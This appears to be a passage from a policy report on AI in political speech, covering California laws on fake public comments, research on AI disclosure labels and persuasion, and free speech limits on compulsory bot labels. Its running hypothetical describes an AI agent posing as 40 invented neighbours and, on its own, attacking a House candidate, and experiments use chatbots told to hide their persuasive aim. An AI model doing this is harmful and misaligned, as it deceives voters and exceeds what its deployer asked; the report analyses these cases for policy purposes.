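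Existing law fit the case poorly. California's bot law covers sales and elections, not comments to an air board. The Political Reform Act of 1974 already prohibited lobbyists and lobbying firms from writing to officials under invented names, or under real people's names without their consent. But it covers lobbying of state bodies, not local ones, and the air district probably counts as local. The Assembly elections committee found only one enforcement case under those rules, a $2,000 fine in 2012 over a letter sent in the name of a nonexistent coalition.

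The Legislature responded with two laws, both of which take effect in January 2027. AB 1736 extends the 1974 ban to organisations that employ lobbyists. Under the old law, a company could send fake letters itself as long as its lobbyists were not involved. A violation is a misdemeanour. The bill passed with no votes against, according to Nakano (2026) in *Legislative Update*, and the governor signed it on July 13. The ban still doesn't apply to local agencies, so it would not cover a repeat of the campaign against the air rules.

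SB 1159, which the governor signed on September 30, is broader. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), it prohibits anyone from knowingly using AI to "falsely represent that a natural person" took part in a government process. The ban covers both state and local agencies, and both real and invented people. The law also excludes AI systems from the meaning of "person" and "member of the public" in the state's laws on open meetings, public records and rulemaking. People may still use AI for their own comments if they send no more than an ordinary person would.

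The new law has three weaknesses. The ban itself names no penalty. It covers only fraud that uses AI, so if CiviClick's denial is true, the ban would not have applied even if every email had been forged. Agencies may check comments with the detection tools that another California law requires from AI companies, but those tools cover images, audio and video, and most public comments are text.

Civil liberties groups objected for a different reason. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) quotes Oakland Privacy's warning that officials would have no clear criteria for deciding which comments came from humans. To decide accurately, they would probably have to pry into the identities of people who are legally entitled to comment under an alias. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could declare someone an AI and ignore them. Partly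 in response, the committee added the ban on false representation and the protection for personal use of AI, but the law still sets no procedure for people an agency mistakes for machines.

The air district is considering a secure comment portal and human verification for every submission, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Verification would have prevented most of the dispute over the 20,000 emails, because each sender would have had to confirm their own comment. It would also discourage some real people from commenting, including those who fear the agency might leak their details.

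### The invented case by telephone, text and email

The Californian non-profit's agent posted its 9,000 messages on social media, where none of the telephone rules apply. The table assumes that the agent instead sent 9,000 messages through another channel without asking anyone's permission, and that the new California laws are in force.

| Channel | Main rule | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to mobile phones in an AI voice | The non-profit needs consent and must identify itself | $4.5 million in damages, or up to $13.5 million if it knew that it was breaking the law |
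| Texts to numbers from a voter list | Federal law probably requires neither consent nor an AI label | Probably none |
| Emails to the city council under 40 invented names | SB 1159 bans the false names if the non-profit knew that the agent was using them | A breach of the law, but with no penalty in the ban itself |

The non-profit could make the same argument about the bus line in calls, texts or public comments, and the model would cost about the same for each. The text campaign would carry the least legal risk, although a text from an invented neighbour could mislead a voter as badly as a call.

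## Whether labels are used and whether they change minds

Labelling rules help voters only if campaigns use the labels and readers respond to them. Researchers have studied both questions, and most of the results are discouraging. But the experiments on readers mostly used chatbots and articles, which differ in important ways from an unlabelled account replying in a public thread.

### How often campaigns disclose AI

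American candidates almost never label the AI content they publish. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) examined the websites, X accounts and emails of 12,977 candidates for federal, state and local office from 2023 to 2025, and found usable content for about 7,100 of them. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 7.6% of 29,996 text samples as wholly or partly AI-written. The language model GPT-5.4-mini classified 6.1% of 104,562 images as AI-generated.

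The researchers then looked for disclosures by searching the website text for AI terms and reading the matches. They found one site that admitted to using AI, but it didn't identify which content. Two of the researchers checked 505 randomly chosen X posts whose images the detector had flagged, and none had a label from the candidate or from X. Spending reports added little, because the detectors found AI content from only about half of the 129 candidates who had reported paying for AI tools.

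The image detector makes a lot of mistakes. The researchers tested it on 340 images, half of them AI-generated, and it classified 78.3% correctly. It missed AI images in 16.5% of cases and raised false alarms in 5.2%. These figures add up to 100%, so they are shares of all 340 images, and the detector therefore missed about a third of the AI images and wrongly flagged about a tenth of the others. It flagged only 6.1% of the campaigns' images, so its false alarm rate must have been lower on campaign material. It is unclear by how much, and some of the 505 unlabelled images probably had nothing to disclose.

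Gueorguieva and colleagues give no error rate for Pangram, the text detector they used. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, who used a newer version, cite reported rates of 0.0041% for false alarms and 0.34% for missed AI text. But Pangram works best on passages of more than 100 words, and Gueorguieva and colleagues excluded samples shorter than 70 tokens, or roughly 50 words. Few replies on X are that long, so this method would skip most of the 9,000 posts in the invented case.

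### State laws on deceptive AI election content

Leaving out a label is often legal. Gueorguieva and colleagues count 26 states that passed laws between 2019 and 2025 on AI content in elections. Texas and Minnesota prohibit certain content, and the other 24 require a disclosure. At least 16 of the 26 laws apply only to deceptive content. Oregon's, for example, covers material that gives a "materially different understanding or impression" from the original image or recording. Nine, including Wisconsin's, are not explicitly limited to deception. Wisconsin's law covers communications about political or social issues that aim to influence an election.

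Many of the laws apply only for a set period before an election, usually 90 days. The penalties vary. Mississippi's law allows up to five years in prison, several states let a candidate sue for damages, and the researchers list no penalty for Nevada, North Dakota or South Dakota. Opponents have challenged some of these laws in court on free speech grounds.

A candidate who asks a model to write a biography, or illustrates a post about schools with a generated image of a classroom, would not break a law against deceptive recordings. Gueorguieva and colleagues did not judge which content was deceptive, so their findings show a lack of openness but not how many candidates broke the law.

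An agent that posts only text is even further from what these laws typically cover. H 5450, a bill that Fábrega and colleagues analysed, defines deceptive synthetic media as an image, audio or video that falsely shows a person doing or saying something. Neither the non-profit's replies nor a generated profile picture of a neighbour who doesn't exist would meet that definition.

### Whether the laws changed what candidates did

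Gueorguieva and colleagues scored each candidate's detectable AI content from 0 (none) to 1 (entirely AI-generated). They compared candidates' scores before and after a state's law took effect, using candidates in other states in the same years to account for the general rise in AI use. Across all offices, candidates under a law scored 0.018 lower, on a slightly transformed scale. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.059 to 0.023, so the data are consistent with no difference.

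The abstract gives only that overall result, but among 817 federal candidates, those under a law scored 0.035 lower (interval −0.064 to −0.005). The researchers call this difference modest, but it is more than half the average score for House candidates in 2024, which was 0.062. An effect that large would be surprising, since most of these laws do not restrict ordinary AI writing.

The federal result held up when the researchers varied their method, but it may still be due to chance. They made 12 comparisons, by level of office and measure of AI use, and only two had intervals that excluded zero. Both were for federal candidates and measured nearly the same thing. In a separate regression, the pattern was reversed, with AI scores about 6% higher under disclosure laws and 15% higher under prohibitions. The researchers caution that their results do not show the laws caused any change.

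The study's measure also does not match what the laws require. Disclosure laws require candidates to label certain AI content, not to use less of it. Because the data contained almost no labels, the study could not show whether the laws had made labelling more common.

Candidates have reasons to leave labels out, since a campaign can benefit from using AI but lose support by disclosing it. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite an experiment by Matthew Dempsey in which voters who saw an AI disclosure rated candidates as less authentic and less trustworthy. According to *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026), labels on TikTok reduced engagement with AI posts, while people's AI-written or AI-edited posts on LinkedIn received more comments and reactions than their other posts.

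### Labels that platforms add

Platforms can label AI content when users don't, but they usually need a technical signal to do so. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded images and videos from ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The files carried standard provenance signals (hidden data recording how a file was made), but the platforms labelled only 61% of them.

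Label coverage was worse for posts on subjects where EU law expects large platforms to manage risks, such as harm to elections. The researchers searched for such posts and identified 43 deepfakes by hand, of which only 14 (33%) had a platform label. Deepfakes in their sample had a median of 160,000 views. X does not require its users to label AI content.

These figures are for images and video. An agent's typed replies carry no such signal, so they are even less likely to be labelled automatically. Rijsbosch and colleagues also cite a 2025 audit by the research group AI Forensics, in which fewer than half of the posts from AI-run TikTok accounts had any disclosure. The account owners had added almost all of the disclosures, and TikTok had labelled only 1% of the posts.

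### An experiment with a persuasive chatbot

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether disclosure weakens persuasion when people do see it. They recruited 1,500 UK adults in the last week of July 2026, just before the EU's machine disclosure rules took effect. Each participant rated one of 60 policies on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with a bot that argued for the policy, and rated it again. The bot had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade. Participants knew the chat was campaign outreach.

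The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups. The bot was identical for all of them, and the server running it had no information about which group a participant was in.

| What participants saw | Number of participants | Average shift towards the bot's position | Said they had talked to an AI chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 509 | 12.6 points | 98% |
| A card and a permanent banner stating that it was an AI | 494 | 13.1 points | 99% |
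| The same, plus its purpose and instructions | 497 | 6.3 points | 99% |

Adjusted for participants' initial opinions, the estimated effect of the AI label was 0.06 points. Because an imprecise study can produce an estimate near zero even when a label has an effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran an equivalence test. They chose a margin of 3.7 points before collecting the data, then tested whether they could rule out a larger effect in either direction. The 90% confidence interval ran from −1.97 to 2.08, well inside the margin. The label may still have had an effect of about two points, roughly a sixth of the bot's influence.

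The most likely explanation is that people already knew they were talking to a chatbot. Even without a label, 98% recognised this, and 29.5% of that group wrongly remembered seeing a label. Among those who got the label, 97.8% remembered it, so poor visibility does not explain the result.

The intent disclosure warned people, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", and named the position the bot would argue for. It also told them that the bot had been instructed to hide its aim, and quoted its instructions. Compared with the AI label alone, this disclosure reduced the shift in opinion by 6.8 points. The estimated effect was a reduction on all 60 issues. Participants in this group argued back more and were more aware of the attempt to persuade them, but they weren't significantly angrier. The researchers tested all these elements together, so it is unclear whether stating the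 bot's purpose would have worked without quoting its instructions.

Knowing about the intent to persuade weakened the persuasion but did not stop it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot instead argued covertly against users' views on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the conversation allowed. Survey experiments had already shown that chatbots instructed to persuade can change political attitudes, but over eight weeks this one moved users' attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, a very small shift. The effect was small partly because politics rarely came up. That limit does not apply to an agent that searches for people already complaining about traffic.

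Participants who saw the intent disclosure also considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, while the AI label alone had no such effect. Deployers therefore have good reason to describe their purpose vaguely or falsely, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that these disclosures should be binding and open to audit. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) instead presents an interface that flags a chatbot's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives in each message, which would not depend on the deployer's honesty.

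### Undisclosed accounts in a feed

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that their results do not cover AI content in social media feeds, where readers may not know who or what wrote a post. Participants in their experiment knew that a campaign's chatbot was talking to them. Someone who gets a reply from an agent with a human name has no reason to assume they are talking to a chatbot. In the group chats that Yan and colleagues studied, people could hardly tell AI teammates from humans.

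No published experiment appears to have compared labelled and unlabelled AI accounts in a live political thread. The closest real case was an experiment from November 2024 to March 2025 in which University of Zurich researchers ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. According to *How Far Did They Go?*, the accounts used claims about identity as one persuasive tactic. None of the accounts was disclosed as AI, so the experiment cannot show what effect a label would have had.

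Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, came closer to the uncertainty about authorship that people face in a feed. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting a policy, with a label naming an AI or a human expert as the author, or with no label. Of those who saw no label, 31% thought an AI had written the message, 39% thought a person had, and the rest were unsure. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average, and the difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points. The AI label therefore had no detectable effect, even though most people who saw no label did not think an AI was the author.

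But those messages were short, evidence-based policy briefs, which a reader can judge without knowing the author. They covered subjects such as geoengineering, on which few people have firm views. The label also described the author as an "expert" AI model. A message from an invented neighbour saying that the bus got her to work on time relies on the reader believing that she exists. Gallegos and colleagues expect a label to reduce persuasion more when AI writing sounds more personal.

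Other experiments suggest that labels affect how people judge a text more than what they think about its subject. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed a nationally representative sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, with an AI label at the end for half of them. The label lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.16 on a five-point scale and made people less interested in the policy, but did not change their support for it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a research survey, describes a study in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI author instead of a human one, but such judgements are weaker evidence than a measured change of opinion.

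Labels have also made little difference in conversations among several people. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, added a bot to political chatrooms to raise arguments that participants had missed. The bot widened the discussion about as much when people knew it was an AI as when they did not. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, gave awards to Reddit users from accounts that appeared to be either humans or bots. The awards did not make users more active, and a bot's award could make them less active if it came with a note saying they had won a random draw.

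Comment sections are the setting most like the invented case. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) placed two comments under Facebook posts from a racial justice organisation and showed the posts to about a million Americans. In a related survey experiment, opposing comments made attitudes less progressive and reduced donations to the organisation by 7.2%. People wrote all the comments, and none were labelled.

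Whether an AI label would weaken such comments depends on why they work. Donati and Song explain the effect mainly by attention, because a comment that contradicts the post stands out and draws readers' focus away from it. A comment labelled as AI could do that just as well. But if readers also treat comments as evidence of what other people think, a label should weaken them considerably, because a bot's comment is not evidence of anyone's opinion.

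### What a label is for if it does not reduce persuasion

A label lets people decide whether to take part in a conversation, which matters even if it would not change how they react to the arguments. Someone might spend ten minutes debating a bus line with a neighbour but not with software. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could not measure whether labels lead people to opt out, because they required participants to complete at least two rounds of chat. In real life, a label might reduce a bot's influence by leading people to ignore it.

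The effect on trust is harder to predict. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises research which found that putting warnings on disputed content makes people more willing to believe items without a warning. If AI labels work the same way, covert AI accounts would benefit when honest deployers label theirs. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk and Karahalios, 2026) cites an experiment with a similar result for images. AI labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI-generated pictures, but they made people more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made pictures and more sceptical of true claims with labelled pictures.

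People who think they are seeing a mix of human and AI content may instead become suspicious of all of it. In an experiment with Airbnb profiles, also summarised in the EEG paper, attributing a profile to AI reduced trust only when readers believed the profiles were a mix of human and AI writing. Which reaction is stronger probably depends on how reliable people think the labels are. Platforms left two-thirds of high-risk deepfakes unlabelled, so a missing label is not a reliable sign that a person made the content.

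Labels also help with enforcement. If a law simply requires a label, officials can show a breach with a screenshot and proof that the account is automated. A label that names the deployer also gives officials someone to contact, and if the name is false, the label is written evidence of deception.

In an astroturfing campaign, labels can correct readers' mistaken impression of how many independent speakers there are. If 40 accounts all carry the name of the same non-profit, readers can see that they are hearing from one organisation. This is useful even if labels don't make AI arguments less convincing.

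### A label for the invented case

The non-profit could put "AI bot" in all 40 account names and begin every reply with the following label, here calling the ballot measure Measure A:

> AI bot, paid for by [name of non-profit] to win support for Measure A.

With a 30-character name, the label takes up 80 characters, about half as many as Clock Tower X's foreign agent label. It covers the machine, the sponsor and the purpose. A longer notice, pinned to the top of each profile, could add what does not fit:

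> An AI writes every post on this account, and nobody checks them first. [Name], a California non-profit, runs this account and 39 others. The AI is instructed to win support for Measure A. Contact: [email address].

People misread vaguer labels, so the notice specifies that AI writes every post. According to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), earlier research found that AI labels reduced trust in headlines, even true ones, because readers assumed that AI had written the whole text. If the non-profit's staff started reviewing the posts, the notice should mention it.

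The words "AI bot" should satisfy the bot laws in California and New Jersey, and a visible label on every reply should also satisfy the EU's duty to label political text. No law covered so far requires a deployer to publish its agent's instructions. Publishing them would probably lose the non-profit some support and might attract the kind of disapproval that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured, so few deployers are likely to do so voluntarily.

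The label would also become inaccurate on day 12, when the agent starts attacking the House candidate. The words "AI bot" and the sponsor's name would still be true, but the stated purpose would mislead voters who read any of the 1,140 attacks. An intent disclosure describes what the deployer asked for, so someone has to check that the agent is still doing it. Software could hold back any post that names a candidate, and an employee could read a small sample of replies. One in five replies attacks the candidate, so someone who read ten randomly chosen replies from day 12 would have about an 89% chance of seeing at least one attack.

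## Free speech limits on compulsory disclosure

A deployer can adopt such a label voluntarily, but an American law that requires one must satisfy the First Amendment, which courts apply to laws that compel speech as well as laws that restrict it. Judges reviewing a disclosure law first choose a level of scrutiny, which determines how good a reason the government needs and how closely the law must fit that reason. A law that passes easily at one level can fail at another.

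### Anonymous leaflets and named sponsors

In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets in Westerville, Ohio, against a school tax that residents were about to vote on. She signed some of them only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio required campaign literature to carry its author's name and address, and the state fined her $100.

In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down Ohio's law by seven votes to two. The Court held that voters' interest in knowing who wrote a leaflet did not justify forcing the author to give her name. Ohio had to show that its rule was narrowly tailored to an overriding public interest. That is very close to what courts now call strict scrutiny, a test few laws survive, under which the government must prove that a law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means available.

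The non-profit in the invented case could compare itself with McIntyre, since it is also arguing anonymously about a local vote. But McIntyre was one resident expressing her own opinion, while the non-profit's 40 invented neighbours make one organisation look like a crowd. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who agreed with the result in McIntyre's case, wrote that states might still require speakers to identify themselves "in other, larger circumstances". A machine disclosure also burdens an anonymous speaker less than a sponsor disclosure, because the words "AI bot" do not name anyone.

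The Court has been much more willing to accept sponsor disclosure. *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) allowed companies to spend freely on elections, but by eight votes to one it also upheld the duty to name the sponsor of election advertisements and report the spending. The Court applied exacting scrutiny, which requires a substantial relation between the disclosure and a sufficiently important public interest, and found that helping voters know who is speaking about a candidate was important enough. In 2021, when the Court struck down California's demand for charities' donor lists, it added that a disclosure law must be narrowly tailored, although it need not be the least restrictive option.

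Sponsor disclosure can be lawful in local campaigns too. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, allowed San Francisco to require that advertisements about ballot measures name a committee's main donors and some of those donors' own donors.

A reply on X falls between these cases. Like McIntyre's leaflets, it costs nothing to place, but the speaker may be an organisation with a budget. A state rule requiring sponsors' names on unpaid posts would be most likely to survive a legal challenge if it applied only above a certain level of spending or number of posts.

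### When the state writes the words

Courts are more suspicious of laws that require a speaker to deliver a message the state has written. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against two notices that California required from pregnancy centres that oppose abortion. Licensed centres had to tell clients that the state offered free or cheap abortions, and unlicensed centres had to disclose that they had no medical licence.

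The state wanted a more lenient test, under which government can require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services unless the requirement is unjustified or unduly burdensome. The Court held that the notice for unlicensed centres failed even that test. An unlicensed centre's billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word notice, in as many as 13 languages.

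In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made large social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court applied strict scrutiny and held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to take positions on disputed subjects. A federal trial judge in California has since read the decision to require strict scrutiny for any transparency law that compels non-commercial speech. On that reading, a compulsory bot label on political posts would be very hard to defend in California. The decision can also be read more narrowly, because a statement that software runs an account is factual and doesn't commit the deployer to an opinion.

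Companies have had less success challenging some other disclosure duties. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that a district court refused to block a California law that requires AI companies to disclose what data they train their models on. Elon Musk's xAI has appealed.

In *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), the Fourth Circuit considered a disclosure duty placed on the publisher of a message instead of its sponsor. After Russian interference in the 2016 election, Maryland required websites that carried paid political advertisements, including newspapers' sites, to publish the buyers' names and payments and keep records for state inspection. Several newspapers sued and won. The appeals court found that the law failed even exacting scrutiny, so it didn't have to decide whether strict scrutiny applied. It objected that the law burdened neutral publishers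 and was poorly suited to its purpose, because Russian operatives had relied heavily on free posts, which the law did not cover.

### Whose speech is an agent's post?

All of these cases involved human speakers or organisations run by humans. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection collected several scholars' views on AI output when it considered AB 410, the failed bill that would have required most autonomous bots to identify themselves.

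Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, thinks AI has no more free speech rights of its own than a toaster does. He adds that restricting an AI's output can still violate its users' rights, but that government may stop an AI that is operating on its own. His colleague Lawrence Lessig describes a continuum along which machines' speech at some point stops being attributable to the people who coded them. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), Peter Salib argues that a model's output is not the speech of its developer, who neither chooses nor can predict the particular words.

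In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson agree that AI programs "have no self to express" but conclude that the Constitution probably protects the output, mainly because the people who use AI have rights to speak and to listen. The right to listen is a strong argument against banning AI posts but a much weaker one against requiring labels, because a label leaves the post in place and gives the reader more information.

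The Supreme Court hasn't settled whether the First Amendment protects what an AI system writes. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) was about Texas and Florida laws that limited how social media companies moderate posts. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett distinguished an algorithm that carries out a human's decision from a system that uses a language model to decide for itself what to remove. When the model decides, she wrote, technology "may attenuate the connection" to a human being's protected choice. No other justice joined her opinion, which was about removing posts rather than composing them. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined at an early stage to treat the output of the companion chatbot Character.AI as protected speech.

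The main disagreement is therefore over how much a person has to choose for a message to count as their own. The non-profit chose a side in the ballot campaign and told the agent to win support for it, but did not choose the words. A candidate who uses a speechwriter may not choose the words either, but she reads the speech and decides to deliver it. The non-profit can reasonably claim the message, if not the wording, of the 7,860 posts about the ballot measure as its own. Its claim to the 1,140 attacks on the House candidate is much weaker, because nobody at the non-profit decided to say anything about that race.

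In *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019), Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo accept that requiring bots to disclose that they are bots does not directly censor anyone, but they focus on the people such a law could affect by mistake. If an official or platform wrongly accuses an anonymous person of being a bot, that person's easiest way to prove otherwise may be to reveal their identity. Lamo and Calo also warn that private companies and other governments could use bot labels to filter out bot speech, including jokes and art.

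The point about anonymity matters more now that language models write like people. McIntyre's right to leave her name off a leaflet would do little to protect her anonymity if her neighbours could force her to reveal her name by reporting her as a bot.

### The objection to labelling every bot

The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that requiring labels on all bots, not only malicious or deceptive ones, would serve no significant interest and would violate the First Amendment. It pointed out that some chatbots only deliver answers people wrote in advance, and that people also code the more sophisticated ones.

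The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called both of the group's conclusions debatable. It accepted that a scripted bot is an extension of its programmer's speech, but argued that a language model's output is different because programmers do not set the rules the model follows and cannot always predict what it will write. Even after narrowing the bill to bots without human oversight, it conceded that a person might calibrate a bot so closely to their own message that their free speech rights would apply.

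One reason the committee gave against strict scrutiny was that the bill did not restrict what a bot said, as long as it disclosed that it was a bot. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral laws, which means the law must serve an important government interest and not burden much more speech than necessary. The argument is not conclusive, because in *NIFLA* the Supreme Court treated an order to deliver a particular message as a regulation of content.

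The committee's other reason was that courts routinely uphold disclosure laws, and it quoted a 2018 federal appeals decision, *Citizens United v. Schneiderman*. That decision upheld New York's demand for charities' donor lists, but it is a weaker precedent than it appears because the Supreme Court struck down California's similar demand three years later.

The free speech group FIRE objects more broadly in *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026). It argues that compulsory labels make people express government views they may not hold, that blanket notices cover many harmless conversations, and that fraud and defamation laws already deal with the real harms. The first argument doesn't fit a factual notice such as "AI bot" very well. The second is stronger, since few people need a warning that a shop's order-tracking assistant is software.

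Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that an AI label made practically no difference to a chatbot's persuasiveness, so a challenger could argue in court that a compulsory label burdens speech without protecting voters. The state could answer that its interest is in informing people, whatever they then decide. In *Citizens United*, the government did not have to prove that sponsors' names changed anyone's vote.

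### Autonomy weakens both sides' arguments

If Sunstein, Lessig and Justice Barrett are right, a deployer's free speech claim becomes weaker as its agent acts more independently. The government's case may weaken too. California's 2018 bot law requires proof that the deployer intended to deceive people, which is harder to show when the deployer never saw the agent's words.

A deployer that wrote a detailed life story for each invented neighbour would have a fairly strong claim that the posts were its own expression, but the life stories would also be evidence of its intent. A deployer that gave the agent a single goal and never checked on it again would have a weak speech claim but a good defence under California's law, which requires intent.

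New Jersey's bot law avoids the problem of proving intent by not requiring it, but this leaves the law more exposed to a constitutional challenge. That challenge would be weakest for agents that run without supervision, for which intent is also hardest to prove. A duty without an intent requirement is therefore best suited to fully autonomous accounts that look human. No court appears to have ruled on the constitutionality of either state's bot law.

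### Rulings on election deepfake laws

Courts have ruled on several state laws against deceptive AI content in elections. None of these cases concerned a bot label, but the judges' reasoning about compulsory disclaimers could affect a law that requires one.

| Law | What it does | Result by late 2026 | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Bans deceptive AI audio and images about elections, with a label required for satire | A federal court struck it down in August 2025 | Free speech and vagueness |
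| California AB 2655 | Requires large platforms to remove deceptive election content | A federal court struck it down in August 2025, and the state appealed | Conflict with federal law protecting platforms |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Bans deceptive AI media in election advertising unless it has a disclaimer | A federal court struck it down in January 2026 | Free speech and vagueness |
| Montana SB 25 | Requires a disclaimer on certain negative AI advertisements | A federal court blocked it for two plaintiffs in September 2026 | Probable free speech violation |
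| Minnesota's deepfake law | Bans deepfakes meant to influence an election, even with a label | Still in force | The challenger waited too long for an early order |

California's AB 2839 came before a court because of a parody video that Christopher Kohls posted in July 2024. The video used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice to call her the "ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled it as parody, but the law would have required a disclaimer in a particular form.

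In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, and mentioned the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire. California's deepfake law still failed strict scrutiny because it punished false content that could harm a candidate but not false content that could help one, and it let almost anyone who received a video sue over it. The state could instead have used defamation law, limited the ban to lies about when and where to vote, or relied on fact-checking such as Community Notes.

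California argued that the satire label deserved the lower scrutiny that courts give to campaign finance disclosure. Mendez disagreed. He wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke" and found that it could fill the whole screen in many videos.

Mendez decided the challenge to AB 2655 without ruling on free speech, according to Courthouse News. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) rests on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for what their users post. That protection would not help the non-profit, which runs the accounts and does not host anyone else's posts. California appealed in September 2025. Kohls's side filed its answer in March 2026, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a history of the case by his lawyers at the Hamilton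 Lincoln Law Institute. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled since.

In *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii ruled against Hawaii's law even though the law exempted anyone who added a disclaimer. The disclaimer had to stay on screen for the whole of a video, in letters at least as large as any other text. The plaintiffs were the satirical site The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien, who wanted to post an AI image of Donald Trump endorsing the state's Democratic governor.

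In extracts from the ruling in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), the state did not deny that less restrictive alternatives existed, arguing only that they would be less effective. Judge Shanlyn Park rejected this argument, pointing to fact-checking, public education and existing defamation law. She also found the law too vague because it punished people for recklessly disregarding a "risk" of changing how people vote, and speakers would have to guess how an official would assess that risk.

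Montana's case shows how limited a successful challenge can be. Accountability in State Government, a political committee, sent out flyers with photographs of candidates that it had altered with AI, for example by adding pride flags, and three candidates complained. According to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026), Montana's law requires a disclaimer on AI advertisements that run within 60 days of an election and depict a candidate or party with intent to injure their reputation or deceive a voter.

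The day before the August court hearing, the state's election regulator conceded that the flyers were protected satire, according to the committee's lawyers in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*. Judge Susan Watters still blocked enforcement against the committee and its treasurer, Dan Bartel. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* explains that she limited the order to them because of a 2025 Supreme Court decision restricting orders that protect people outside a lawsuit. Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* that Bartel could run his AI advertisements before the November elections, but other campaigns still had to comply with the law.

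Minnesota's law is stricter than Montana's and has survived so far for procedural reasons. A federal appeals court refused in February 2026 to block it because the challenger, state representative Mary Franson, had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). Musk's X Corp. has also sued, and the state wants a judge to dismiss that case, arguing that X faces no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

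These rulings have not stopped states from regulating. Vermont's law on synthetic media in elections took effect in March 2026, five weeks after the Hawaii decision, according to WashU Law's *Regulating AI in Political Media*. That survey also lists California's AB 2355, which requires political committees to label advertisements that AI has generated or substantially altered. None of these rulings concerned AB 2355. It applies to committees' own advertisements, so its closest precedent is *Citizens United*.

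A bot label is easier to defend than a deepfake ban because officials need not decide whether a post is true or might harm a candidate. Anyone can dispute an agent's claim about bus times, but usually only the deployer knows that one organisation runs 40 accounts, so the argument that critics can simply reply is also weaker against labels. The greater legal risk is that judges in the California and Hawaii cases treated compulsory disclaimers as speech subject to strict scrutiny. Those trial court rulings do not bind other judges, but an appeals court could adopt the same reasoning.

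### Disclosure rules most likely to survive

On these precedents, a machine disclosure law would have the best chance if it did the following:

- It places the duty on the deployer, since *McManus* went against a law that burdened neutral publishers.
- It covers only accounts that run without human review and that a reasonable person could take for human.
- It requires a short statement of fact and lets the deployer choose the wording.
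- It leaves enforcement to public officials and does not let every recipient sue.
- It lets people who are wrongly accused of being bots clear themselves without revealing their names in public.

Limiting the law to elections would keep the label off harmless chatbots, which would address much of the Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection. But it would also single out speech by subject, which usually triggers strict scrutiny. A law covering every subject avoids this problem, but the government would have to justify burdening more harmless conversations. A law aimed at accounts that pass for human, whatever they talk about, is probably the better compromise.

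The length of the label also matters. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit blocked a San Francisco health warning that would have taken up 20% of each advertisement for sugary drinks. The 80-character label suggested for the non-profit would use 29% of a 280-character post, and Clock Tower X's foreign agent label would use 59%. Putting "AI bot" in the account name takes no space from the post, so a law that accepted this would be much safer from a free speech challenge than one that required the full label in every reply.

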